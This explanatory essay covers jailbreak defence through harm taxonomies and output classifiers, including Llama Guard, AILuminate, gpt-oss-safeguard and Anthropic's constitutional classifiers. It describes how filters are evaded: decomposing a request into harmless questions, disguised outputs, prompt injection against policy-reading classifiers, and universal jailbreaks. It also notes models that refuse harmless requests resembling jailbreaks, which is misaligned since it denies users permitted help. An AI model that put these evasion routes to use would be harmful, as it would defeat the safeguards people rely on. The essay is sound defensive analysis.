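# Harm taxonomies and output classifiers as specifications of misuse robustness

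## Why jailbreak defence lacks a list of inputs to defend against

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a language model to produce content that its safeguards should block. Companies that offer chat assistants train them to refuse some requests, such as those for help making a weapon, and many also filter what users type and what the assistant replies. People keep finding ways around both the training and the filters.

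One way to defend against jailbreaks without a list of inputs is to write down what the assistant must never produce and enforce those rules with software. A harm taxonomy is a written list of harm categories, with guidelines on what falls inside each. An output classifier is a model that scores a reply for forbidden content, and an input classifier does the same for a prompt. Together, the taxonomy and classifiers specify misuse robustness by defining what counts as withstanding an attack. Security specifications more often begin with an account of what the attacker can do. Jailbreak research has no such account that anyone finds satisfactory, and the reason goes back to how researchers first posed the problem for images.

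### The worst-case objective

In the 2010s researchers found that they could alter a photograph too slightly for a person to notice and still make an image classifier name the wrong object. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the defender's task as a single formula:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x' \in S(x)} L(\theta, x', y)\Big]$$

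For an image $x$ with correct label $y$, the threat set $S(x)$ contains the inputs that the defence has to withstand, here the altered images $x'$ that the attacker may submit. The loss $L$ is a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse, and the attacker picks the $x'$ that makes it largest. The defender then chooses the model's parameters $\theta$ to minimise this worst loss, averaged over images and their labels. In the paper's experiments, $S(x)$ contained every image in which each pixel was within a fixed distance of the corresponding pixel in $x$.

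A defender who drives that loss close to zero gets a guarantee against every member of $S(x)$, including attacks not yet invented, but no guarantee against anything outside it. The best network that Mądry and colleagues trained on handwritten digits got more than 89% right under the strongest attacks in their tests. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) attacked the same defence by altering only the background of each picture. The digits stayed legible, but the network's accuracy fell to zero. Drawing one line across the picture at a random angle also fooled the network, after a median of six tries.

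The edit set also let evaluators reuse labels. A slightly altered photograph of a cat is still a photograph of a cat, so an evaluator can take the label from the original and score thousands of altered images without anyone looking at them. Without the restriction to small edits, evaluators need another source of correct answers.

Suppose a bookseller applies the formula to a chat assistant that may discuss a certain detective novel but must not reveal the murderer. A reader types "Who did it?" and the assistant declines. An edit set around that question would contain misspellings of it, and a more generous set would also contain paraphrases, such as "Which character is the killer?" The bookseller could train against all of these and still have no protection from a reader who asks for the letter the detective might write to her sister after the trial, or for casting notes for a stage version.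 Those requests are not variants of "Who did it?" or of any other original, because the reader starts with an empty box and may type anything into it.

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, trace the difference between image attacks and jailbreaks to the property being defended. With images, the right answer depends on the input. Swapping a cat for a dog is not an attack, because the classifier should change its answer, so researchers had to limit attacks to edits that preserved what the picture showed. A language model should never give a harmful reply, whatever the prompt, so the problem itself gives no basis for excluding any prompt as an attack.

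Researchers have mostly responded by letting the attacker enter any text. *JailbreakBench* (2024), a public benchmark, defines jailbreaking as a search through token sequences of any length, where tokens are words or pieces of words. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026), which compares seven models, also allows arbitrary text and repeated attempts, and a judge decides from the reply whether an attempt succeeded. The remaining limits tend to concern the attacker's access to the model. The attacker in *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreak robustness, may write any prompt but may not retrain the model or write the opening words of its reply. Some current work still provides guarantees for small edits. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (Maloyan, 2026) proves an upper bound on a system's vulnerability to attacks that stay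 close to the original input. For other attacks, the thesis offers a model calibrated on experiments instead of a proof.

If $S(x)$ is all possible text, the formula still makes sense, but nobody can compute the maximum. Rando and colleagues point out that text comes in discrete units, so the gradient methods that find worst-case images work poorly on it, and that human attackers had outdone automated search in the experiments they cite. In practice, a defender who tries to train against all text trains against whichever attacks people have found.

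### Two early replacements for the edit set

Well before chat assistants became common, image researchers doubted that real attackers would limit themselves to small edits. Gilmer and colleagues inferred a shared set of rules for attackers from more than fifty papers on defences, but found no compelling example of a real attacker who would have to obey them. People who illegally stream pay-per-view boxing crop the picture or re-film a television screen, and their viewers tolerate the result. Spammers who hide an advertisement in an image compose the image from scratch, so there is no original for it to resemble. The field's favourite example is a stop sign with subtle markings that fool a self-driving car, but an attacker could knock the sign over instead.

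The paper proposed replacing the set of allowed edits with a range of rules for the attacker. The strictest rule allows only changes that no person could detect, and the next allows changes that preserve the content. Looser rules allow any input that looks unsuspicious, or any input that carries a required payload, such as a spammer's advertisement. The loosest rule allows any input at all. The paper argues that researchers should choose among these rules by pointing to an actual system and the people who attack it. This advice is sound, but for jailbreaks it leads to the loosest rule. The defender then learns only that the input is unconstrained, and still lacks a way to tell a right answer from a wrong one.

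*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposes a contest in which human judges determine the right answers. A model must label each image "bird" or "bicycle", or abstain. Attackers have full access to the model's code and may submit any image. An attacker wins if the model confidently gives one label to an image that every judge agrees plainly shows the other. The defender is not penalised when the model abstains on a suspicious image, but to enter, the model must correctly label 80% of a private set of ordinary photographs, which rules out abstaining on everything. The defender whose model is first to go 90 days without a successful attack would win the large prize.

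So unanimous human judgement replaced the set of allowed edits. This depended on a question that people could easily answer about almost any picture, and the organisers excluded pictures for which people could not. The idea also went largely untested. A December 2019 entry scored 100% against each of the fixed attacks in the warm-up round, but the *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* repository still describes the open contest as in preparation.

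### Forbidding replies

The feature of jailbreaks that ruled out an edit set also suggests another approach. If a reply is unacceptable whatever the prompt, the defender can describe replies and leave prompts alone. Let $H$ be the set of forbidden replies. The requirement becomes

$$\Pr\big[\text{reply} \in H \mid x\big] \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every input } x$$

where $\varepsilon$ is some very small number. This is an output-side specification: it names forbidden outputs and applies to every possible input. Rando and colleagues report that some researchers think it makes jailbreaks an easier problem than misclassified images, since the model need only avoid certain outputs and has no changing set of right answers to track. They are unpersuaded, because the same dangerous knowledge can take so many forms that defining and checking "never" stays hard. There is also a question that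 the formula does not settle. The words "for every input" spare the defender from writing a threat set, yet somebody still has to choose the inputs on which to train and test, and that choice may amount to a threat set under another name.

In a narrow setting it is possible to prove something of this kind. Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, consider a business that wants its chatbot to stay on one subject, for example a health service whose bot should not help with tax fraud. A large general model proposes a reply. A small guide model, trained only on text about the permitted subject, then computes how probable that reply would be as ordinary text on the subject. The system accepts the reply only if the large model's probability does not exceed the guide's by too great a ratio. Otherwise it draws again, up to $T$ times, and then abstains.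 For a reply $y$ of $N$ tokens, the chance that the system produces it is at most

$$2^{kN} \cdot T \cdot G(y)$$

where $G(y)$ is the guide's probability and $k$ sets the permitted ratio per token. The prompt appears nowhere in this expression. The guide never reads it, so no wording of the prompt can raise the ceiling.

The proof covers one reply at a time, and $H$ contains many. Emde and colleagues would like to add up the ceilings over all of $H$, but the number of possible replies grows exponentially with length and nobody can describe $H$ precisely. They instead use the highest ceiling in a finite sample of forbidden replies. In their worked example, a firm handles ten requests a second and will tolerate one forbidden reply a year, which requires an $\varepsilon$ of about $10^{-9}$. That figure caps each sampled reply separately, so a thousand of them could together be a thousand times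 as likely. The method also needs a subject narrow enough to train a guide on, which a general-purpose assistant lacks.

### A classifier in place of the forbidden set

For general assistants, developers use a trained classifier $C$ in place of $H$. It gives each reply a score between 0 and 1, and the system blocks every reply that scores at or above a threshold $t$. If the software works, users never see a reply that scores $t$ or more, whatever they typed. The output-side condition therefore holds for the set of replies that score $t$ or more, and the only remaining uncertainty is how closely that set matches $H$.

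The gap consists of missed harm, meaning replies in $H$ that score below $t$, and false positives, meaning harmless replies that score above it. Lowering the threshold catches more harm but blocks more harmless replies, and raising it does the reverse. Where to set it depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Gilmer and colleagues give the example of spam filters, whose designers would rather let an advertisement through than lose an important message. Designers of a filter for weapons instructions would rather block a harmless reply than miss a harmful one.

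*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes an early and unusually well-documented filter of this type, built at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. A language model read three sentences of a story and proposed a fourth, and a classifier had to reject any fourth sentence that introduced an injury. The researchers used a written definition, applied by human labellers, in place of an edit set. A sentence counted as injurious if, on its most natural reading, it introduced a new injury to a living person or animal, or revealed an earlier injury to be worse than the reader would expect. The injury had to be at least as bad as a bruise or a cut, and illness and death counted too. A separate document covered edge cases. Attackers could write anything that fit a format of four sentences and 256 tokens.

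The team set the threshold so low that the final classifier rejected any sentence to which it gave more than a 0.18% chance of containing an injury. On ordinary stories it missed 2 of 2,447 injurious sentences and rejected 24.5% of the harmless ones. These rejections did little harm because the story model could always propose another sentence, and human raters liked the filtered stories almost exactly as much as the unfiltered ones. But someone who asks an assistant a chemistry question needs an answer to that question, and a filter that blocked a quarter of harmless exchanges would ruin the product. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) therefore treat a low false-positive rate as a condition of deploying their *Constitutional Classifiers*, which screen for weapons information.

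Even with this strict threshold, the filter was far less reliable than the one in Emde and colleagues' example. Ziegler and colleagues estimated that about 2 in 100,000 sentences that passed the final filter still contained an injury. At ten requests a second, that would mean a failure about every 80 minutes, even without an attacker. The estimate is also uncertain because it rests on two misses in a test set of about 100,000 snippets. Confirming a rate near one in a billion by random sampling would take billions of labelled examples.

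### Where the scheme can fail

The people who write $H$ can get it wrong. If the bookseller forbids replies that name the murderer, the rule allows a reply that clears every other suspect and forbids a harmless list of the dinner guests in chapter one, if the murderer is among them. Rando and colleagues note that "harmful" has no formal definition, and give the example of a user who pastes in a harmful text and asks the model to repeat it. The reply contains forbidden content, but the user has learned nothing. Definitions are hardest to apply when somebody is deliberately testing their limits. Labellers in the injury project disagreed about 0.39% of ordinary snippets and 10.2% of adversarial ones. Part of that rise came from the instructions, which pushed contractors towards borderline cases by asking them to get the classifier's score as low as they could while keeping the injury.

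A good definition does not help if $C$ disagrees with $H$ on replies that an attacker can induce. The bookseller's assistant might give the murderer's name in a disguised form that the reader can decode but the classifier cannot. Accuracy on ordinary text is weak evidence that the classifier will catch such replies, because attackers look for replies that ordinary text does not contain. After Ziegler and colleagues trained their classifier on successive rounds of attacks, the average time contractors needed to find a sentence that beat it rose from 13 to 26 minutes with the team's editing tools, and from 20 to 44 minutes without them.

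Four months later, the team was less optimistic. The follow-up post *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (Ziegler, 2022) reported that a colleague had spent about 40 minutes constructing a sentence in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier gave it a 0.10% chance of containing an injury, low enough to pass. Because the colleague could write the fourth sentence by hand, the episode shows that the classifier and the definition disagreed badly, but not whether the story model would ever have produced such a line. The post also suggests that much of the measured improvement came from the classifier learning telltale signs of the attacks in its training data. If so, those attacks served as an unwritten threat set, and it is doubtful that the classifier protected against others.

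Testing can hide this kind of disagreement. Many evaluations use a language model to judge whether a reply is harmful. Rando and colleagues warn that an output filter built much like the judge may get a near-perfect score even though both miss the same harmful replies.

Finally, the harm may arise outside the text that $C$ classifies. A reader could ask the bookseller's assistant on Monday where the cook was at midnight, on Tuesday where the gardener was, and so on through the household, and then work out who the murderer is. Each reply is harmless by any sensible definition, so a perfect classifier would pass them all. Rando and colleagues raise the possibility that a user could assemble dangerous knowledge in the same way, from the answers to smaller, harmless questions. Gilmer and colleagues argued in 2018, writing about images, that if an attacker can reach the goal more easily without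 causing a labelling error, a threat model limited to labelling errors probably omits something important about the system's security.

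## Written harm categories for moderating any conversation

Most assistants will discuss almost any topic, so a developer specifying the forbidden set $H$ for one needs a similarly broad list of harms. The lists in use range from hate speech and fraud to nerve gas, and are much broader than the bookseller's single rule.

If a developer only trains a model to refuse, the rule exists only in the model's parameters, and outsiders can discover it only by trying prompts. Anyone can read a published taxonomy, and a lawyer or regulator can object to a particular line in it. Competing developers can adopt the same categories and compare results. If the law changes, a developer can rewrite a paragraph and adjust the classifier without changing the assistant. The same classifier can also guard several assistants.

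### Categories, dividing lines and examples

A category's name only loosely defines what belongs in it. "Violence" might or might not include a news report, a boxing manual or a murder mystery. Each category therefore needs a guideline for what it includes and excludes, along with example texts that people have already labelled. Human labellers use these examples to decide cases that the guideline leaves open, and the classifier learns from them.

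*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes an early system of this kind, which OpenAI built for language-model traffic. It has five main categories: sexual content, hateful content, violence, self-harm and harassment. The first three are graded by severity. Under violence, the worst grade covers extremely graphic material and the next covers threats and support for violence, while neutral depictions in context are allowed. The classifier is a small GPT model with eight outputs, which score the text for each main category and for the worst grade of each of the first three.

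Much of the work went into finding harmful texts to label. Only 0.04% of the sampled user prompts involved self-harm, so random sampling would have given labellers few examples. The team added texts that the current classifier scored highly, and texts that it scored near 0.5, where it was least certain. This made harmful texts 10 to 22 times more common in the labelling queue, depending on the category.

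Despite careful labeling, the classifier learned patterns that weren't in the guidelines. It gave high hate scores to texts containing "#", probably because many hateful training examples were tweets. Markov and colleagues also acknowledged that it handled typos and adversarial inputs poorly.

### Llama Guard puts the policy in the prompt

OpenAI's categories were fixed outputs, so adding one required more training. Meta's Llama Guard, whose weights were released, is a language model that takes the taxonomy in its prompt, followed by the conversation (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023, *Llama Guard*). The model answers "safe" or "unsafe" and lists any violated categories. The probability of that first word serves as the score, and a developer can apply a threshold to it as before.

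The taxonomy has six categories: violence and hate, sexual content, guns and illegal weapons, controlled substances, suicide and self-harm, and criminal planning. The prompt also specifies whether the model should judge the user's message or the assistant's reply. These are different tasks because users mostly ask for things and assistants mostly supply them. In the paper's example, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the assistant suggests stealing one from a zoo. The question is safe, but the reply falls under criminal planning.

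Meta's red team, the staff who attack its models to find weaknesses, labelled 13,997 prompts and replies for training and testing. The researchers randomly deleted categories from the training examples so that the model would use the list in its prompt instead of a memorised one. Sometimes they deleted the category that a text violated and changed its label to "safe". A model trained this way should label a burglary plan "safe" if the operator's list has no category for crime.

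The paper scores classifiers by the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged texts that violate the policy, and recall is the share of violating texts that the classifier flags. The area summarises both over all thresholds, and a perfect classifier scores 1. On Meta's own test set, Llama Guard scored 0.945 for prompts and 0.953 for replies, against 0.764 and 0.769 for OpenAI's moderation tool. The comparison favours Llama Guard because the labels followed Meta's taxonomy. Markov and colleagues had seen the same effect with their own classifier. It beat Perspective API, a tool for moderating online comments, wherever the two could be compared on OpenAI's data, but lost to it on four of five categories in a set of comments labelled for toxicity.

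A better test of adaptation was OpenAI's set of 1,680 labelled texts, on which OpenAI's tool scored 0.856. Llama Guard scored 0.837 with Meta's categories in its prompt and 0.847 with OpenAI's. When the researchers added descriptions and two to four examples for each OpenAI category, it reached 0.872 without any retraining. But switching from Meta's categories to OpenAI's raised the score by only 0.010, which could be noise on a set this small. The two taxonomies also overlap so much that a model could do well here even if the new text hardly affected it.

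### A shared list, and a reply that two lists treat differently

MLCommons, a nonprofit whose members include companies and universities, wrote a taxonomy that isn't tied to a single product. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger et al., 2025) presents the taxonomy's twelve hazard categories, which add subjects such as defamation, privacy and intellectual property to those on Meta's list. Most of the crime categories allow a reply to describe the crime but not to enable, encourage or endorse it. General principles cover harder cases. Labellers judge the reply and use the prompt only as context. Common knowledge is usually acceptable. Characters in a story may say things that the assistant may not say in its own voice, so one fictional bank robber can urge another to carry out a robbery.

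Suppose a user asks when voting ends and the assistant replies, "The polls close at 8 p.m." Under Llama Guard's taxonomy this reply is safe, since it has nothing to do with violence, sex, weapons, drugs, self-harm or crime. Under AILuminate it is a violation, because the specialised advice category covers elections as well as medical, legal and financial matters, and a reply that gives the time of voting needs a disclaimer. If the assistant adds that the user should check with the local election office, the reply passes. Labellers do not check accuracy in this category, so the reply passes or fails on the disclaimer alone, whether or not the closing time is correct.

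Two classifiers could disagree about this reply without either making an error, because Meta and MLCommons defined $H$ differently. Taxonomies also differ on fiction. Markov and colleagues note that theirs labels "I will kill you" as violence even though the sentence may be unobjectionable in a story, whereas AILuminate has its exception for characters. A moderation classifier's accuracy figure therefore means little unless the reader knows which taxonomy was used to label the data.

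### How far labellers agree

People using the same taxonomy can still disagree about what it covers. Markov and colleagues cite a 2016 study of hate speech in which agreement between the authors, amateurs and experts was only 14%. To address such disagreement, OpenAI held regular sessions on disputed cases and rewrote the instructions afterwards. For AILuminate, three people labelled each sampled reply and the majority decided. A majority vote produces a usable label but doesn't show how people disagreed. Markov and colleagues warn that the majority can also outvote members of the groups that the hateful text is about, whose dissent may be informative.

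*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer MLCommons standard in which labellers give each reply two scores from 0 to 2 instead of a single verdict. Legitimisation measures how far the reply treats the hazardous behaviour as acceptable, and enablement measures how far it helps someone carry it out. A reply that condemns burglary and then explains how to do it would score 0 for legitimisation and 2 for enablement. A separate document sets the rules for converting the scores into a verdict for each category, so MLCommons can change the thresholds without having everything relabelled.

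Human raters agreed more than the team had expected, while the automated judges tended to label safe replies unsafe. The paper cautions against attributing the agreement to the new scores, because the texts, reviewers and instructions had also changed. Agreement also doesn't guarantee that labellers are right. Ghosh and colleagues report that MLCommons brought in a mental-health group at Stanford to examine replies about self-harm, because ordinary labellers may miss harmful replies that a psychiatrist would catch.

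### Classifiers that read a new policy each time

By 2025 several groups had extended Llama Guard's approach to any policy. The bookseller could paste in a rule about the murderer, with its exceptions, and replace it when the next novel came out. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, an open-weight model in two sizes, reasons in writing about the policy it receives before it labels a text. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends it for subtle subjects when a developer has few labelled examples and can tolerate a delay.

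In *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), OpenAI describes a test in which the model received several policies at once and had to label the text correctly under all of them. The larger version did this 46.3% of the time and the smaller 43.6%, compared with 43.2% for gpt-5-thinking, OpenAI's general reasoning model. OpenAI adds that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better. The company uses smaller, faster classifiers in its own products to choose which content a slower policy-reading model should examine.

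In *SafePyramid*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) tested the same ability more systematically. They generated 1,000 conversations in ten domains adapted from AILuminate, and wrote three policies for each with the help of language models. The first policy has about 16 rules that a model can judge independently. The second adds exceptions and conditions, which brings it to about 29 rules. The third has a similar structure but uses invented terms, so that a model cannot rely on what it already knows about safety. The researchers tested models on the whole policy, and also on one rule at a time with the relevant context already gathered. The percentages below are the share of cases in which a model identified exactly the rules that the conversation violated.

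| Model and method | Independent rules | Exceptions and conditions | Invented terminology |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy | 54.0 | 35.3 | 12.9 |
| GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | 47.8 | 51.5 | 12.1 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy | 38.6 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5 | 42.3 | 8.0 |

These numbers are low even though GPT-5.5 had the best average on the paper's main measure among ten general models, but the scoring is strict. A model that judged each rule correctly 96% of the time, with independent errors, would get about 52% of the 16-rule policies entirely right. A filter that only has to decide whether to block a reply can misidentify some of the rules and still make the right decision. The answer key also contains errors. Models supplied the labels by majority vote, and human experts who checked a sample agreed with a little over 90%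 of them.

Strict scoring does not explain why gpt-oss-safeguard fell from 38.6% to 2.0% once rules had exceptions. On those policies, its answers differed from the answer key on 52.3% of the rules that either marked as violated. It recovered to 42.3% on single rules, which suggests that it can apply a rule but has trouble working out how 29 fit together. Checking them one by one takes about 29 runs per conversation. The middle column probably matters most in practice, because real policies have many exceptions. AILuminate's guidelines, for example, have one for fiction and another for disclaimers.

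Training on one set of rules also transfers poorly to others. According to *DynaGuard* (2025), standard safety training raised a small model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 41.0 to 79.6 on a safety benchmark, but only from 26.7 to 33.3 on a benchmark of user-defined rules. Zhang and colleagues object that the second benchmark includes rules such as "Never use emojis", so part of the difference may have little to do with safety. But *UniGuard* (2026) found a similar pattern in a classifier trained on written policies. The classifier's score rose from 64.78 to 70.26 on new cases from the same collection and barely changed on two other benchmarks.

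Speed is an easier problem to solve. *LPG* (Li, Zhao and Xiao, 2026) compresses a classifier's reasoning into ten internal tokens and has the classifier output only a verdict and the clauses violated. The resulting model averaged 84.5% accuracy on policy benchmarks and ran about 11 times faster than a reasoning model of the same size. An operator can now change the policy in a few minutes and get quick verdicts under it, but still has to test whether the classifier applies the new text correctly.

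### Known jailbreaks against the shared list

AILuminate's prompts imitate users who ask for harmful content outright and users who know a little about safeguards and might pretend to be safety researchers. Ghosh and colleagues say that an expert who adapted to a particular model would get a substantially higher rate of unsafe replies. They report preliminary work by the company PRISM Eval, whose automated tool raised the effectiveness of its prompts from 8% to 78% in fewer than five rounds of revision.

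MLCommons later built a jailbreak benchmark around the taxonomy. *AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025) introduced the draft version. Evaluators send a model a hazardous request in plain form, then versions rewritten with known jailbreak techniques, and score all the replies by the same standard. The "resilience gap" is the fall in the share of safe replies. MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* reports that across 39 text models, the average safety score fell by 19.81 percentage points and 35 of the models received a lower grade.

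The first full version, in October 2026, covered eight models with openly available weights. Maple and colleagues chose 264 requests, 24 for each of eleven hazards, and rewrote them using eleven attacks. Unsafe replies rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. This increase was smaller than the draft's, but the models, requests and attacks were different, so it doesn't show progress. Nearly all of the increase came from the three smallest models, which averaged a rise of about 21 percentage points. By subtraction, the average change for the five larger models was close to zero, and three of them gave fewer unsafe replies under attack than without it. The paper offers several explanations, including real robustness, errors by the automated judges, and models that refuse anything resembling a jailbreak, even if the request is harmless. Models that refuse for this last reason have learned to recognise attacks,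 and might still give unsafe replies to a new kind of attack.

These figures describe assistants, with classifiers acting as judges, so they do not show how often rewording gets past a filter. Maple and colleagues also ran a twelfth attack, based on deceptive framing, but left it out of the results because of a limitation in their automated evaluator. They dropped specialised advice as well, since somebody using a jailbreak is already ignoring disclaimers. The reply about polling hours, a violation in the ordinary benchmark, is therefore irrelevant in the adversarial one. The hazard list applies to replies from any prompt, but MLCommons needed a second taxonomy, which sorts attacks into seventeen mechanisms, to choose its test inputs.

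A classifier that reads instructions has a further weakness, because the text it is judging may contain instructions too. Inan and colleagues warned that such text might alter or bypass Llama Guard's intended use. OpenAI tested gpt-oss-safeguard in chat, where a user's message tried to make it say "access granted" against the operator's instructions. The larger version resisted 72.8% of the time, compared with 78.0% for the general model OpenAI built it from. The smaller version resisted 51.2% of the time, compared with 63.9% for its parent. These tests did not involve labelling content, so they suggest a possible attack but do not show how often it would work on a filter.

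The main objection to broad taxonomies is that their classifiers were built for ordinary traffic, which differs from what a determined attacker sends. The developers largely accept this. Goel and colleagues reply that nobody can eliminate jailbreaks, but that several layers of defence and continuous testing can make them rarer and less harmful. OpenAI adds that resistance to jailbreaks matters less for gpt-oss-safeguard because the model is meant for internal use, where users can't reach it. OpenAI's reply is weak when the model serves as a filter, because an attacker can write the text it judges.

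The reply from Goel and colleagues works well for harassment or hate speech, where a filter that stops most of the abuse prevents most of the harm, but badly for nerve gas, where an attacker needs only one good answer and can keep trying. If a filter stops 95% of attempts and each attempt is independent, the attacker needs about twenty attempts on average. AILuminate bases its overall grade on the percentage of unsafe responses across all twelve categories, so a usable weapon recipe counts as much as an answer about polling hours that lacks a disclaimer.

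## A narrow rulebook enforced by trained classifiers

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, handles the nerve-gas problem with a much shorter list. The classifiers described here screen only for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. For harassment, fraud and polling hours, Anthropic relies instead on Claude's ordinary refusal training and on other safeguards.

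A short list is easier to enforce strictly, because a strict filter on a few subjects gets in the way of few people. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) adds that most users never run into a filter on weapons production, so few have reason to look for a way past it, and that those with legitimate work in the area can apply for an exemption. A filter on all twelve AILuminate hazards would give novelists, lawyers and teenagers a reason to look for jailbreaks, and some would publish what they found.

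### What a novice needs from a jailbreak

Sharma and colleagues narrow the target further. They aim to stop people with little scientific training from using a model to do what would otherwise take an expert, rather than to stop every harmful answer. To help such a person, the model's answers have to be reliably correct, because a novice cannot check them, and detailed enough to follow without already knowing the procedure. The work also has many steps, so a jailbreak has to succeed on nearly every question. The paper calls a prompting strategy that meets all these needs a universal jailbreak.

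Anthropic can tolerate some failures because it assumes that the novice will ask dozens of questions over weeks or months. It expects highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks to be available on at most one day in every five to ten, because its staff would notice and fix each one. A novice who needs steady advice for two months would keep losing access, but one who could get a complete plan in an afternoon and follow it without further help would need only one day when a jailbreak is available. Anthropic says that it has no confident view of how likely this second case is, and that its protection is weaker against threats that require only a little guidance.

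### Multiplying the steps

To show why many steps favour the defender, Sharma and colleagues model a process in which all $N$ steps must succeed. They assume the attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, because their most successful bug-bounty participant got detailed answers to six out of ten questions. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting detailed answers to all five steps of a five-step process is $0.6^5$, about 8%. For ten steps it is $0.6^{10}$, about 0.6%.

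The chance of success is higher than that, because a novice can sometimes manage with a partial answer. The model assumes that the attacker gets a partial answer in the other 40% of cases, and that a step works 95% of the time with a detailed answer and 50% of the time with a partial one. The chance of completing a step is then

$$0.6 \times 0.95 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.77$$

compared with 0.95 for someone using a model without safeguards. The table gives the resulting chances of completing the whole process. Its last column keeps all of these numbers but drops independence. There, 60% of attackers have one jailbreak that gets a detailed answer at every step, and the other 40% get partial answers throughout.

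| Steps | No safeguards | Classifiers, independent steps | Classifiers, one jailbreak for every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 27% | 48% |
| 10 | 60% | 7% | 36% |
| 50 | 8% | 0.0002% | 5% |

If the steps are independent, the classifiers make a 50-step process about 36,000 times less likely to succeed, which the paper rounds up to five orders of magnitude. If one jailbreak works for every step, they reduce the chance of success by less than half. Nearly all of the protection in the model therefore comes from assuming independence, which a universal jailbreak would violate. The model is best read as an estimate of what an attacker can do while nobody has a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues call it illustrative and say that real steps depend on one another.

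Anthropic has some evidence that getting past its classifiers on one question does not give someone the answers to the rest. In a public challenge with eight questions about chemical weapons, 339 people got past the classifiers on the first question and only four answered all eight. Many people may have given up, so the time and effort that later questions took are better evidence of whether each one was a new obstacle. The sixth question took at least 40 rounds of feedback from an automated grader, and people who had already answered seven questions needed at least three more hours for the last one. A strategy that had worked several times still needed adapting, and a real novice would have no grader to show when an answer was good enough.

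Evidence from computer security is less reassuring. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes the best universal jailbreak from the company's automated search. With blocking turned off, the model solved 83.0% of a set of hacking tasks under the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak barely reduced its performance. With blocking on, the success rate was 10.0% at first and 0% after OpenAI had worked on the defences. A single jailbreak can evidently leave a model almost as capable as before over hundreds of actions, if the filters miss it.

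Steps also differ in difficulty. In the bounty that supplied the 60% figure, only four reports answered the hardest question and more than 30 answered the easiest. Uneven difficulty helps the defender if the attacker cannot avoid the hard steps. Five independent steps with success chances of 90%, 90%, 60%, 50% and 10% still average 60%, but the chance of completing all five is 2.4%, compared with 8% if each step had a 60% chance.

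The many-steps argument is weaker if the attacker can retry failed steps. OpenAI makes a version of this argument for hacking, saying that the attacker's effort rises exponentially if every turn needs a separate jailbreak. That is true if each failure sends the attacker back to the beginning. If each attempt has a 60% chance of success, completing ten steps in a row would then take about 411 attempts on average, compared with about 17 if the attacker can repeat just the step that failed. Which figure is closer to the truth depends on whether a novice can recognise a bad answer and whether repeated attempts get the account banned. OpenAI does suspend accounts for this, and its threat model for biology relies on frequent refusals and bans to wear the attacker down. The exponential argument therefore depends on account enforcement as well as on the classifiers.

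Anthropic also tested directly whether a jailbreak helps a novice. It asked 24 people with scientific or technical backgrounds, but none in biology, to plan how to acquire an infectious virus. Eight had only internet search, eight had a model without safeguards, and eight had a guarded model with a working jailbreak built into a tool. Biosecurity specialists graded the plans. The group with the unguarded model did significantly better than the others, while the jailbreak group did about as well as the group with internet search. With groups this small, the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Anthropic also warns against assuming that other jailbreaks degrade answers as much as this one did.

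### From written rules to training data

The rulebook, which Anthropic calls a constitution, lists harmful and harmless content in plain language. (It is separate from the document of the same name that describes Claude's character.) The example Sharma and colleagues published is about chemical weapons. Its harmful content covers acquiring, producing, preparing and delivering the chemicals in Schedule 1 of the Chemical Weapons Convention, along with ways around export controls and supplier checks.

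The harmless half is much longer. It includes school chemistry, soap, fireworks and the chemistry of baking. It also includes counterfeiting money and planning a school shooting, which are harmless only in the sense that this classifier should let them through. Other entries, such as "Increasing concentration when working" and "Developing release systems for a computer program", share words with the harmful rules, presumably so that the classifier learns what the rules mean instead of which words they contain.

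Writing down what is harmless also makes the classifier better at catching harm. Adding training data from the harmless list improved robustness by more than 40% in the paper's tests. If a classifier confuses soap-making with weapons production, its designers have to raise the threshold to let soap-making through, which also lets real attacks through. A classifier that can tell the two apart can use a lower threshold without blocking more innocent conversations.

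Anthropic turns the rules into training data with a helpful-only model, which is trained to help but not to refuse. This model writes prompts for every category in the constitution, then writes harmful and harmless replies to them. It still sometimes refuses, so another model removes the refusals before they enter the data under the wrong label.

Software next augments the examples by translating and paraphrasing them, varying the operator's instructions, wrapping the prompts in known jailbreak techniques, and combining these changes. A translated request for a forbidden procedure is still a request for that procedure, so it keeps its label. The early image researchers got their labels in much the same way, by altering pictures in ways that preserved what they showed.

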